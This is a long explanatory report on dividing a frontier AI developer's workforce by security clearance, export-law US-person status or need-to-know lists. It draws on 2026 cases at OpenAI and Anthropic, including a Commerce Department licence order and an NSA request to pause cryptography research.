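# Splitting a frontier AI developer into cleared and uncleared workforces

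## What clearances, US-person rules and need-to-know limits restrict

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at the limit of current capability, may choose to reserve its most sensitive work for vetted staff, or the US government may press it to do so. This split raises the questions of whether the work can be separated cleanly, which staff would be excluded from the sensitive part, and whether research would slow or people would leave.

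How the workforce is split depends on what "vetted" means. In US practice, a company could divide its staff by government security clearance, by status under export law, or by its own access list.

### The clearance

A security clearance is a US government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. For employees of private companies, the governing rule is 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020). Before seeing classified information, a cleared employee must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means that someone who already holds the information has judged that the employee's work requires it.

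Officials classify information at three levels, based on how much its disclosure could harm national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). The Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own access authorizations, L and Q. One tier of background investigation covers L, Confidential and Secret access, and a deeper tier covers Q, Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information (SCI). SCI is intelligence material that needs extra protection because of the sources and methods behind it.

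An employer may request a clearance only for its own employee or consultant, and only after deciding that access is essential to a classified contract. The manual requires contractors to keep requests to the minimum and forbids using them to build "a cache of cleared employees". The national laboratories work under similar limits. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory holds no classified material, and its policy, *Security Clearances* (2025), rules out clearances "in anticipation of unspecified classified work". A company can start the process before a new hire's first day, but only after it and the hire have committed to the job in writing, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance.

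An AI developer cannot get 300 researchers cleared just because their work might become sensitive. It needs a classified contract, and each researcher needs a role in it. The developer also cannot classify its own model as Secret, because only officials whom the government has designated in writing can make the original decision to classify information.

The applicant proves citizenship and fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86. Investigators then check records and, where needed, hold interviews, and some agencies add a polygraph. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts 95% of federal background investigations, according to its *Personnel Vetting*. A trained official, the adjudicator, decides the case under the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. Their subjects include allegiance,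 foreign influence, foreign preference, debts, drugs, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information.

The adjudicator weighs favourable and unfavourable facts about the whole person, but must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues tell applicants in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, a RAND guide, that no single issue is automatically disqualifying. That is a fair description, though SEAD 4 also allows adjudicators to refuse a clearance based on one guideline alone.

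Guideline B, on foreign influence, probably matters most to a workforce as international as an AI developer's. Contact with a relative, friend or colleague abroad becomes a concern when it creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. Adjudicators also consider the country involved, including whether it has a record of targeting US citizens for secrets. They can count infrequent contact or deep and longstanding ties to the United States in the applicant's favor.

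Continuous vetting uses automated searches of government and commercial records to check for new problems for as long as a person holds a clearance. For contractors' staff, DCSA (2026) dropped periodic reinvestigations in May and now requires a new questionnaire every five years at every clearance level. The Berkeley policy still requires reinvestigation every five years for Department of Energy clearances. Its clearance holders also accept random drug tests and credit reporting, and must report all foreign travel, including holidays.

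Only US citizens qualify for a clearance. Naturalised citizens are eligible on the same terms as those born in the country, and can use a naturalisation certificate as proof. The one narrow exception is the limited access authorization, which the government may grant to a non-citizen with unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs, when no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* limits this access to Secret information and to one programme or project, and the access lapses when that work ends. The manual also excludes intelligence information and anything that US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country, which must leave very little that a Chinese citizen could see.

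### The facility clearance, the SCIF and special access programmes

The company itself needs a clearance, called a facility clearance, before any employee can see classified material. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the conditions. A company cannot apply for itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, based on a real need for access. The company must be organised under US law and located in the United States. Three of its people must hold clearances: the senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, the facility security officer, and the official in charge of the insider-threat programme. Other executives may remain uncleared if the government agrees to exclude them formally from classified matters.

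The government also examines foreign ownership, control or influence. If it finds a problem, one remedy is to physically or organisationally separate the part of the company that performs classified contracts. A developer with large foreign investors could therefore have to accept some kind of split to get the facility clearance.

A developer needs further approval to store classified material on site. For sensitive compartmented information (SCI), the approved space is an SCI facility, or SCIF, a room or building that the government has accredited for storing, reading and discussing SCI. Entry is controlled, and personal phones are normally not allowed.

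Cleared staff need further approval for some classified work. A compartment is information open only to people on a named access list, and a Top Secret clearance does not put anyone on that list. A special access programme is a classified programme with its own list and stricter rules than those for its classification level. Only certain senior officials can authorise one. The government decides who gets access to both sensitive compartmented information (SCI) and special access programmes. An employer can only propose names, so a research manager at a developer could run a cleared team without being able to add anyone to it.

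### US persons and deemed exports

Export law divides people by a different criterion. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses, along with many ordinary commercial ones. Under either set of rules, a company can export something without sending it out of the building.

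The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, restrict sharing inside the United States by regulating deemed exports. The bureau's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) define a deemed export as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, does not count. A release can happen through a conversation or by letting someone look at equipment, if that reveals how it works.

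Under 22 CFR 120.62, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a US person is a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual", an immigration-law category that includes citizens, refugees and people granted asylum. Any other individual is a foreign person. The same distinction applies to deemed exports under the EAR.

An employer can determine whether someone is a US person by looking at documents, without investigating them or judging their character. A green-card holder who grew up in Shanghai and has close family there is a US person, while a British engineer on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, no matter how long they have worked with allied governments.

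Foreign persons can still work with some controlled technology. Under the EAR, an employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee only if sending it to the employee's home country would require one and no exception applies. Each application covers one person and must describe the employer's technology control plan, its written rules on who may access controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's policy is to approve an application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the licence conditions, which include a yearly report on the employee's status. The law restricts what a company may show an employee, but it does not stop the company from hiring anyone, as the Bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs* state explicitly.

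The ITAR are stricter than the EAR about nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR attribute a release to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, whereas the ITAR attribute it to every country where the person has ever held citizenship and any country where they are now a permanent resident. An engineer who was born a Chinese citizen and later became Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR. This difference can determine whether a licence is granted, because the State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes.

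These restrictions apply only to controlled information. The EAR does not cover published material or fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Much of what a frontier AI developer knows is neither published nor clearly on a control list, so it is uncertain how much of it the US-person rules cover.

### The company's own list

The third gate, need-to-know, requires no government decision. A company can apply this rule from classified work to ordinary trade secrets by limiting a code repository, computing cluster or project to named people whose jobs require access. The rule need not depend on citizenship. The company may also run its own background checks, but staff who pass are screened, not cleared, and a private employer cannot search intelligence files as government investigators can. The company can, however, update the access list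 on the day someone moves to another team.

### Five employees, three gates

In a hypothetical example, a team of five skilled testers at a US developer checks whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon.

| Employee | Clearance | US-person status (ITAR and EAR) | Company need-to-know list |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizen | Eligible, given a sponsor and a favourable investigation | Passes | Passes if the job requires it |
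| Naturalised citizen with parents in China | Eligible, but the parents raise a foreign-influence question and the result is uncertain | Passes | Passes if the job requires it |
| Green-card holder from Canada | Not eligible; limited access up to Secret in rare cases | Passes | Passes if the job requires it |
| Person granted asylum, from Iran | Not eligible; limited access is barely conceivable, since US officials would have to approve the information for release to Iran | Passes | Passes if the job requires it |
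| H-1B (temporary work visa) holder from India | Not eligible; limited access up to Secret in rare cases | Does not pass; needs a licence wherever the technology requires one for India | Passes if the job requires it |

The company's access list can include the whole team. A US-person rule excludes one member. A clearance requirement excludes three and leaves a fourth in doubt, possibly for a long time. "Reserve the work for a vetted subset" could describe any of these outcomes, so the phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies which restriction applies.

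Every cleared employee is a citizen and so a US person, but the columns do not form a single scale from strict to lenient, because each tests for something different. A US-born citizen with unpaid debts and a recent drug problem may well fail the clearance but still passes the US-person check. A naturalised citizen may also pass one and fail the other, because export law disregards a person's origins once they become a US citizen, while the clearance adjudicator has to ask about their parents. ClearanceJobs' *Naturalized citizens and personnel security clearances*, advice from a recruitment site for cleared work, describes the formal process as identical for naturalised and native-born applicants but expects more foreign-influence issues for the naturalised. A cleared citizen in the sales department passes both government checks but does not belong on the testing team's list.

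Meeting one requirement does not satisfy another, either. If the Indian engineer obtained a limited access authorization, it would not serve as an export licence. The result also varies by nationality within a single row. For a Chinese engineer on the same visa, the State Department's policy of denial rules out any ITAR-controlled part of the job.

### What might go behind a gate

Clearances, US-person rules and need-to-know limits come up most often in four kinds of work. The first is handling model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. The second is developing training methods, the unpublished techniques for producing the next model. The third is dangerous-capability testing, which measures what a model can do in areas such as cyberattack or biological weapons. The fourth is government work, which includes adapting and running models for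 defence and intelligence agencies.

Only classified government work requires a clearance. Dangerous-capability tests come closest to requiring US-person status, because a model under test can generate controlled technical information on demand. Just Security points out that such a test could release that information to whoever runs it, even if the model itself is uncontrolled. The developer mostly chooses which restrictions to apply to weights and training methods. The government can take that choice away at short notice, as the Commerce Department did from 12 to 30 June 2026, when it required a licence for any foreign person to access two of Anthropic's models.

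## How frontier AI developers' staff were divided by late 2026

By late 2026 the leading US developers had divided their staff, mostly by project and seldom by citizenship. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, employed cleared staff for government work. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also limited which employees could access model weights or unreleased research. The US government added to these divisions in 2026. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign persons from Anthropic's newest models. In the autumn the National Security Agency (NSA), the code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, asked developers to pause research on breaking encryption, and by December it was considering whether to require clearances for the people who do that research.

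### OpenAI's cleared group

Most of what is public about OpenAI's cleared group comes from its recruitment. OpenAI's undated job posting *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* is for a manager to run security for its sensitive compartmented information (SCI) and special access programmes. The manager would admit people to these programmes, debrief them when they leave, prepare for government inspections and oversee the building and accreditation of secure facilities. Applicants must already have Top Secret eligibility, SCI access and a counterintelligence polygraph, so OpenAI is looking for someone who already does classified work.

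OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* describes another role, which handles the paperwork. The specialist guides employees through the clearance forms, nominates them for access, arranges their visits to classified sites and keeps their records in government databases. OpenAI wants someone who can handle a "high-volume" queue and reduce the backlog. That suggests more than a handful of cleared staff, although one employee can generate many visit requests and briefings. None of these postings gives a headcount.

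OpenAI's San Francisco job posting *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* connects the cleared work to OpenAI Public Sector, which serves government customers. The officer would help build and accredit facilities, support an insider-threat programme and prepare staff for public-sector projects. The company also mentions "sensitive R&D initiatives" but doesn't explain whether it means classified research or only the adaptation of existing models for agencies.

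Such nominations require a facility clearance and a classified contract, so OpenAI presumably has both. Nothing in the postings suggests that OpenAI requires clearances for the people who train its commercial models. The cleared group appears to be separate from the main research organisation, and an uncleared researcher can work on the next model without dealing with the cleared group.

### The staff behind classified deployments

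Running a model on a classified network requires staff who are allowed to enter the building and see what goes wrong. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems. In its account of the agreement, the company promised that cleared engineers would work with the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would stay involved. Alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended, would not normally need a clearance, so the agreement extended the cleared group beyond security officers and support engineers to some research staff.

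OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon was unpopular with some of its staff. In *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, Gold reported for CNN that activists had chalked questions about the company's red lines on the pavement outside its San Francisco offices, and that many employees felt similarly.

Anthropic had put models on classified networks earlier. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models that it offers only to customers in classified environments. The company and the government then fell out over military use. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's models, and that the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk in early March. Anthropic challenged that designation in court. The dispute shows that a cleared group at any commercial developer is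 vulnerable, because its members' access depends on classified contracts that the government can end for reasons unrelated to the staff.

### Access lists for research and weights

OpenAI's internal limits on information reach many more of its employees than its clearances do. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had tightened those limits after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a competing model that January. OpenAI used "information tenting", under which only people inside a project's "tent" could discuss it. While the company was developing o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, employees had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing the model in shared office space. OpenAI also kept some proprietary technology on offline computers, scanned fingerprints at the entrances to certain areas and blocked unapproved outgoing internet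 connections.

Tenting is a need-to-know rule in the sense of the previous section. The Financial Times described membership as depending on the project. A Chinese citizen on the o1 team would be inside the tent, while a US citizen in marketing would be outside. The company made the changes partly because of foreign espionage, but the restriction it chose did not sort people by nationality.

Anthropic has published limits that are more technical. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are safeguards for models that might help someone build a weapon, and described a two-person rule for access to model weights. It also capped how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a cap makes copying them slow and easier to notice. These measures are meant to prevent theft by a trusted employee, or by an outsider who has taken over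 the employee's account, and they apply to cleared and uncleared staff alike.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out a similar idea in 2024. At one of its security levels, nobody outside the core research team can access raw model weights on their own, with exceptions for business needs. The framework is a plan for what the company would do as its models become more dangerous, so it is weaker evidence of present practice than Anthropic's description of measures already in place.

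### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

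At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement applied to foreign persons at Anthropic's US offices. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

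A person familiar with Anthropic told the magazine Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). The administration disputes this. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or take the model down, and that Amodei had refused.

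Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly often about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters concerned specific buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country. Other agencies did not review the order first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

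#### Why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this was because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered a French citizen using the service from Ohio, and ordinary customer accounts do not include passport information.

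Anthropic knew far more about its employees than about its customers. New employees in the United States must declare whether they are citizens, permanent residents or otherwise authorised to work. The worldwide shutdown therefore shows how hard it is to sort a very large number of customers by nationality at short notice, but it is poor evidence that a developer could not sort its own staff.

#### The effect on Anthropic's staff

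Foreign nationals made up a substantial part of Anthropic's workforce, though nobody has given a figure. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote only that "many" employees were foreign nationals. DW, citing the New York Times, noted that the order could also apply to Anthropic's staff in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

The best evidence from inside Anthropic is of confusion among staff. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* summarises a New York Times report based partly on internal messages. Management's explanation changed several times. Some employees first heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw. One asked whether anyone knew what to believe. The messages show alarm about the company's future and its customers, but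 not how much research foreign employees lost or whether any resigned.

The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) describes foreign engineers as locked out of models they had helped build. The order required this, but the article summarizes other outlets' reporting and includes no first-hand account from an engineer. In its announcements, Anthropic discusses customers and users but does not say whether its US staff kept using the two models internally.

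The order may also have made the repair harder. Over the following two weeks Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model, to block the technique that Amazon had found. Under the letter, any foreign person on that team needed a licence to test the new safeguard on Fable 5. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, so the team was large enough that this was probably a real problem. The company does not mention this problem in its account of the repair.

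#### Whether the order covered green-card holders

Descriptions of the order differ on whether permanent residents lost access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to "foreign national Anthropic employees". Journalists and lawyers used several other terms.

| Wording | Used by | Covers a green-card holder? |
|---|---|---|
| "Foreign person" | Lutnick's letter as quoted by Bloomberg; Mayer Brown; S&P Global | No, under the definition in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) |
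| "Foreign national" | Anthropic; Reuters | Yes in ordinary speech; no if it stands for "foreign person" |
| "Non-citizen" | Kahn; Fortune | Yes |
| Access for "US nationals" only | Albergotti | Yes |

The order very probably did not cover green-card holders. In his letter, which should settle the matter, Lutnick put "foreign person" in quotation marks, as one does with a defined term, and relied on the EAR, which count a green-card holder as a US person. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, uses "foreign nationals" but applies the same definition.

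Anthropic may still have treated permanent residents as covered by the order. It had 90 minutes to comply and faced a threat of criminal penalties, so it had good reason to read the order broadly. Neither of its public statements mentions permanent residents.

#### The legal footing of the order

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to do this, more strongly for customers than for employees. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and a customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on this and other grounds on 23 June.

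An engineer who handles the weights is in a different position from a user, because access to weights probably is a release of technology, as the Harvard Law Review essay concedes in a footnote. A court could therefore have struck the order down for hundreds of millions of users but left much of it in force for a small group of foreign researchers. Mayer Brown also warned that, on a broad reading, a developer might need licences for foreign-person employees who build or maintain its AI infrastructure.

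#### How the controls ended

Lutnick restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff before he restored it for most customers. In a second letter, dated 26 June, he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign national employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as also exempting "Anthropic's foreign national employees". He left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

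On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work on a shared industry standard. None of these commitments concerns whom Anthropic employs or how it vets them.

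The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported that the order had raised fears at other developers of a crackdown on foreign AI talent. According to The State of AI, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The stated reason for the order was a jailbreak, but officials in Washington were also growing more concerned at the time about insider threats at AI companies, according to a Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal.

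### The NSA and cryptography research

The government's next intervention concerned research in cryptography, the mathematics behind the encryption that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. During 2026, AI models became good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption in general use, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These private discussions began in the summer.

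The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). That arrangement would itself split the staff, since only named people could work on cryptography.

The fullest account of what the companies did comes from two anonymous sources who spoke to the news agency Reuters, whose story of 6 December appears as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026):

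- Anthropic's work had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one of the sources.
- Google brought its cryptography research effectively to a standstill in November.
- OpenAI paused too, but the sources gave no starting date. The Information had reported on 30 November that its pause was recent.

VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The Reuters sources were more specific, and the simplest reading of their accounts is that all three companies stopped at least part of the work. Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to a public statement.

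OpenAI and Anthropic had issued that statement jointly on 5 December. They said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were limiting how much their internal and public models could help someone find new attacks. They did not announce a pause or say whether access to the findings depended on citizenship, clearance or job.

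One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and added that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The two-month figure is consistent with a halt that began in October. It measures how long one line of research stopped, and does not mean that Anthropic's models as a whole fell two months behind. Because nobody was allowed to do the work during the pause, the loss was greater than it would have been if a cleared team had carried on.

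#### The clearance proposal

The NSA was also considering permanent rules and had shown the companies a draft. Under the draft, people in the AI industry would need a US clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would see significant findings first, and developers would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News, said it could not determine whether the government meant these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

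Existing clearance rules do not fit the idea well. A mathematician at Anthropic who studies published encryption standards has no classified contract to justify a clearance request. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or commissions. The NSA could perhaps deal with both problems by bringing the research under classified contracts with the developers. Each developer would then need a facility clearance, cleared researchers and an approved place for them to work. OpenAI already seems to have some of this in place.

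Non-American cryptographers would lose the most. One of Reuters' sources said that some might have their own work classified and no longer be able to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict key research to American staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nonetheless accepted the principle, saying on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field. Others in the field were less willing to accept it, and Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that foreign companies would do the research instead.

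A clearance rule would cover only one subject, but it would exclude more people than the June order did. The order very probably did not cover a cryptographer with a green card, but a clearance rule would exclude one. Regaining access would also be harder. Lutnick readmitted Anthropic's foreign employees to Mythos 5 after two weeks with a sentence in a letter. Under a clearance rule, a non-citizen would need a limited access authorization, which does not cover intelligence information, and the NSA would very likely treat code-breaking results as intelligence information.

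## The case for a cleared inner group

Supporters of a cleared inner group extend the reasoning behind the NSA's draft clearance rule, which covers only cryptography, to frontier AI research in general. They argue that foreign states will spend heavily to steal a leading developer's models and methods, that an employee can get round technical defences, and that a company cannot investigate its staff as a government can. They conclude that the few people able to do the most damage should hold clearances and work apart from everyone else.

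Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He wanted to protect both model weights and training methods, which he called algorithmic secrets. He estimated that stealing the methods would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He also thought the methods needed protection first, since the weights of 2024 would soon be out of date while the methods would go into every later model. It is also harder to restrict access to methods, because researchers carry them in their heads, while weights are stored on particular machines.

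### The threat from states and insiders

The most detailed security plan for AI developers is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which a non-profit task force produced with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It plans for an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. Security Level 5, or SL5, is the highest of five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 report for RAND, a research organisation. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts developers at about Level 3, which is enough against criminal gangs and some insiders but not against better-resourced attackers.

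The $1 billion budget is a planning assumption, but there is evidence of real attempts by states and impostors. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try.

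Aschenbrenner illustrated the insider threat with the case of a Google engineer whom US prosecutors had recently charged with stealing AI code. According to the indictment, the engineer pasted source code into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to an outside account. Google did not notice at the time, although Aschenbrenner thought its security was probably the best of any AI developer's. Stealing a method can be even easier, because an employee can explain it in conversation. A cap on outgoing data, such as the one Anthropic uses to protect its weights, would not prevent this.

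An employee who was honest when hired may also come under pressure later. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American developers are Chinese nationals, and warns that the Chinese Communist Party uses family and financial ties as leverage. Naturalisation doesn't end this danger. A clearance takes account of relatives abroad, so it addresses the danger more directly than a US-person rule does.

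### What a government check adds

Thiergart and colleagues designed a private substitute for a government clearance. Every employee would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire, but the company could check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. They call such vetting "inherently limited" and think developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing with the government or new legislation to reach Level 5. They also leave open how to screen non-citizens and staff abroad to an equal standard, and how much monitoring California and Illinois law would permit.

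In later working text for the standard, the SL5 Task Force describes two ways of vetting people at the highest tiers. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates, and the other is the industry's own framework. The task force thinks the partnership gives the strongest assurance, but it requires the government's participation and perhaps a new law.

Aschenbrenner adds that a government can threaten people with prison for leaking secrets. This advantage is smaller than it sounds because stealing trade secrets is already a crime, as the Google prosecution illustrates. The stronger reason for a clearance is that the investigators have access to intelligence files.

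Developers have tried to close part of the gap by hiring. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed by Constantin. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. It also set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. These people know how foreign services recruit, but hiring them doesn't give a developer the authority to look up job applicants in their former agencies' files.

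The government could share some of what it knows without clearing anyone. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that it share intelligence and security expertise with AI companies. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 mentions "assisting with personnel vetting". If an agency could warn a developer about a particular applicant, the developer would get part of the benefit of a clearance and could still employ non-citizens.

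Government vetting has also failed badly at times. Cleared insiders at the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA have betrayed secrets, and Aschenbrenner himself mentions that hackers stole 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He claims only that the government vets people better than a company would, which is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many more insiders it would catch.

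### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices. On 13 October the Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, who was charged with installing the device, allegedly hidden in toilet paper. According to a court filing, the engineer also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne that gives the fullest account, reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit the engineer for a new AI venture. The charge is unproven, and the engineer's lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

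The Washington Post reported on 15 October that the engineer held a green card. A US-person rule would therefore have admitted the engineer to restricted work, while a citizens-only clearance requirement would have excluded them before any investigator looked at their contacts or conduct. This difference is little evidence of how well vetting works. Nobody outside the case knows whether an investigation at the time of hiring would have found anything, or whether there was anything to find yet. Cleared employees must report certain foreign contacts, but someone who planned to plant a device would have every reason not to report them.

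The alleged target was an executive conference room, which a split that restricted access to model weights and training methods would not necessarily have protected. Entry controls and searches for hidden devices might have protected it, whatever the citizenship of the staff. The charging document includes images from a surveillance camera, so ordinary physical security supplied some of the evidence, but only after the alleged installation. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) makes a similar complaint that arrests catch spies once they are already inside.

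Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had been warning about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They had taken their concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Their main complaint was that access was too broad. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read details of sensitive projects unrelated to their job. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged snooping, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

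OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor all the code. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The employees' warnings support giving fewer people access. They are much weaker evidence that those people should be cleared, because a need-to-know list would also have dealt with the problem the employees described.

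### How large the group would be

Aschenbrenner thought that probably only dozens of people at a developer need to know the key implementation details of a given breakthrough. The company could vet, separate and closely monitor those people. But to protect against a determined state, he thought a developer would have to put all research personnel in a SCIF (an accredited secure room) and impose clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Data centres, including those that only run finished models, would also need cleared staff.

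Even if only dozens of people need to know each breakthrough, the cleared group can be large. Suppose a developer has 20 methods worth protecting and 40 people need to know each one. The group would have between 40 members, if the same people work on everything, and 800, if the teams do not overlap. Aschenbrenner's argument is most persuasive for a small group, but his requirements would cover an entire research organisation and exclude nearly all its non-citizens.

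Thiergart and colleagues would instead assign every position at the company to one of five sensitivity levels. They call the highest level a clearance, but the company grants it, so its holders would be screened staff. Obligations increase with the level:

- Everyone completes the private questionnaire, and the company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.
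- From level 3, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- From level 4, they also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references.
- At level 5, they follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after they leave.

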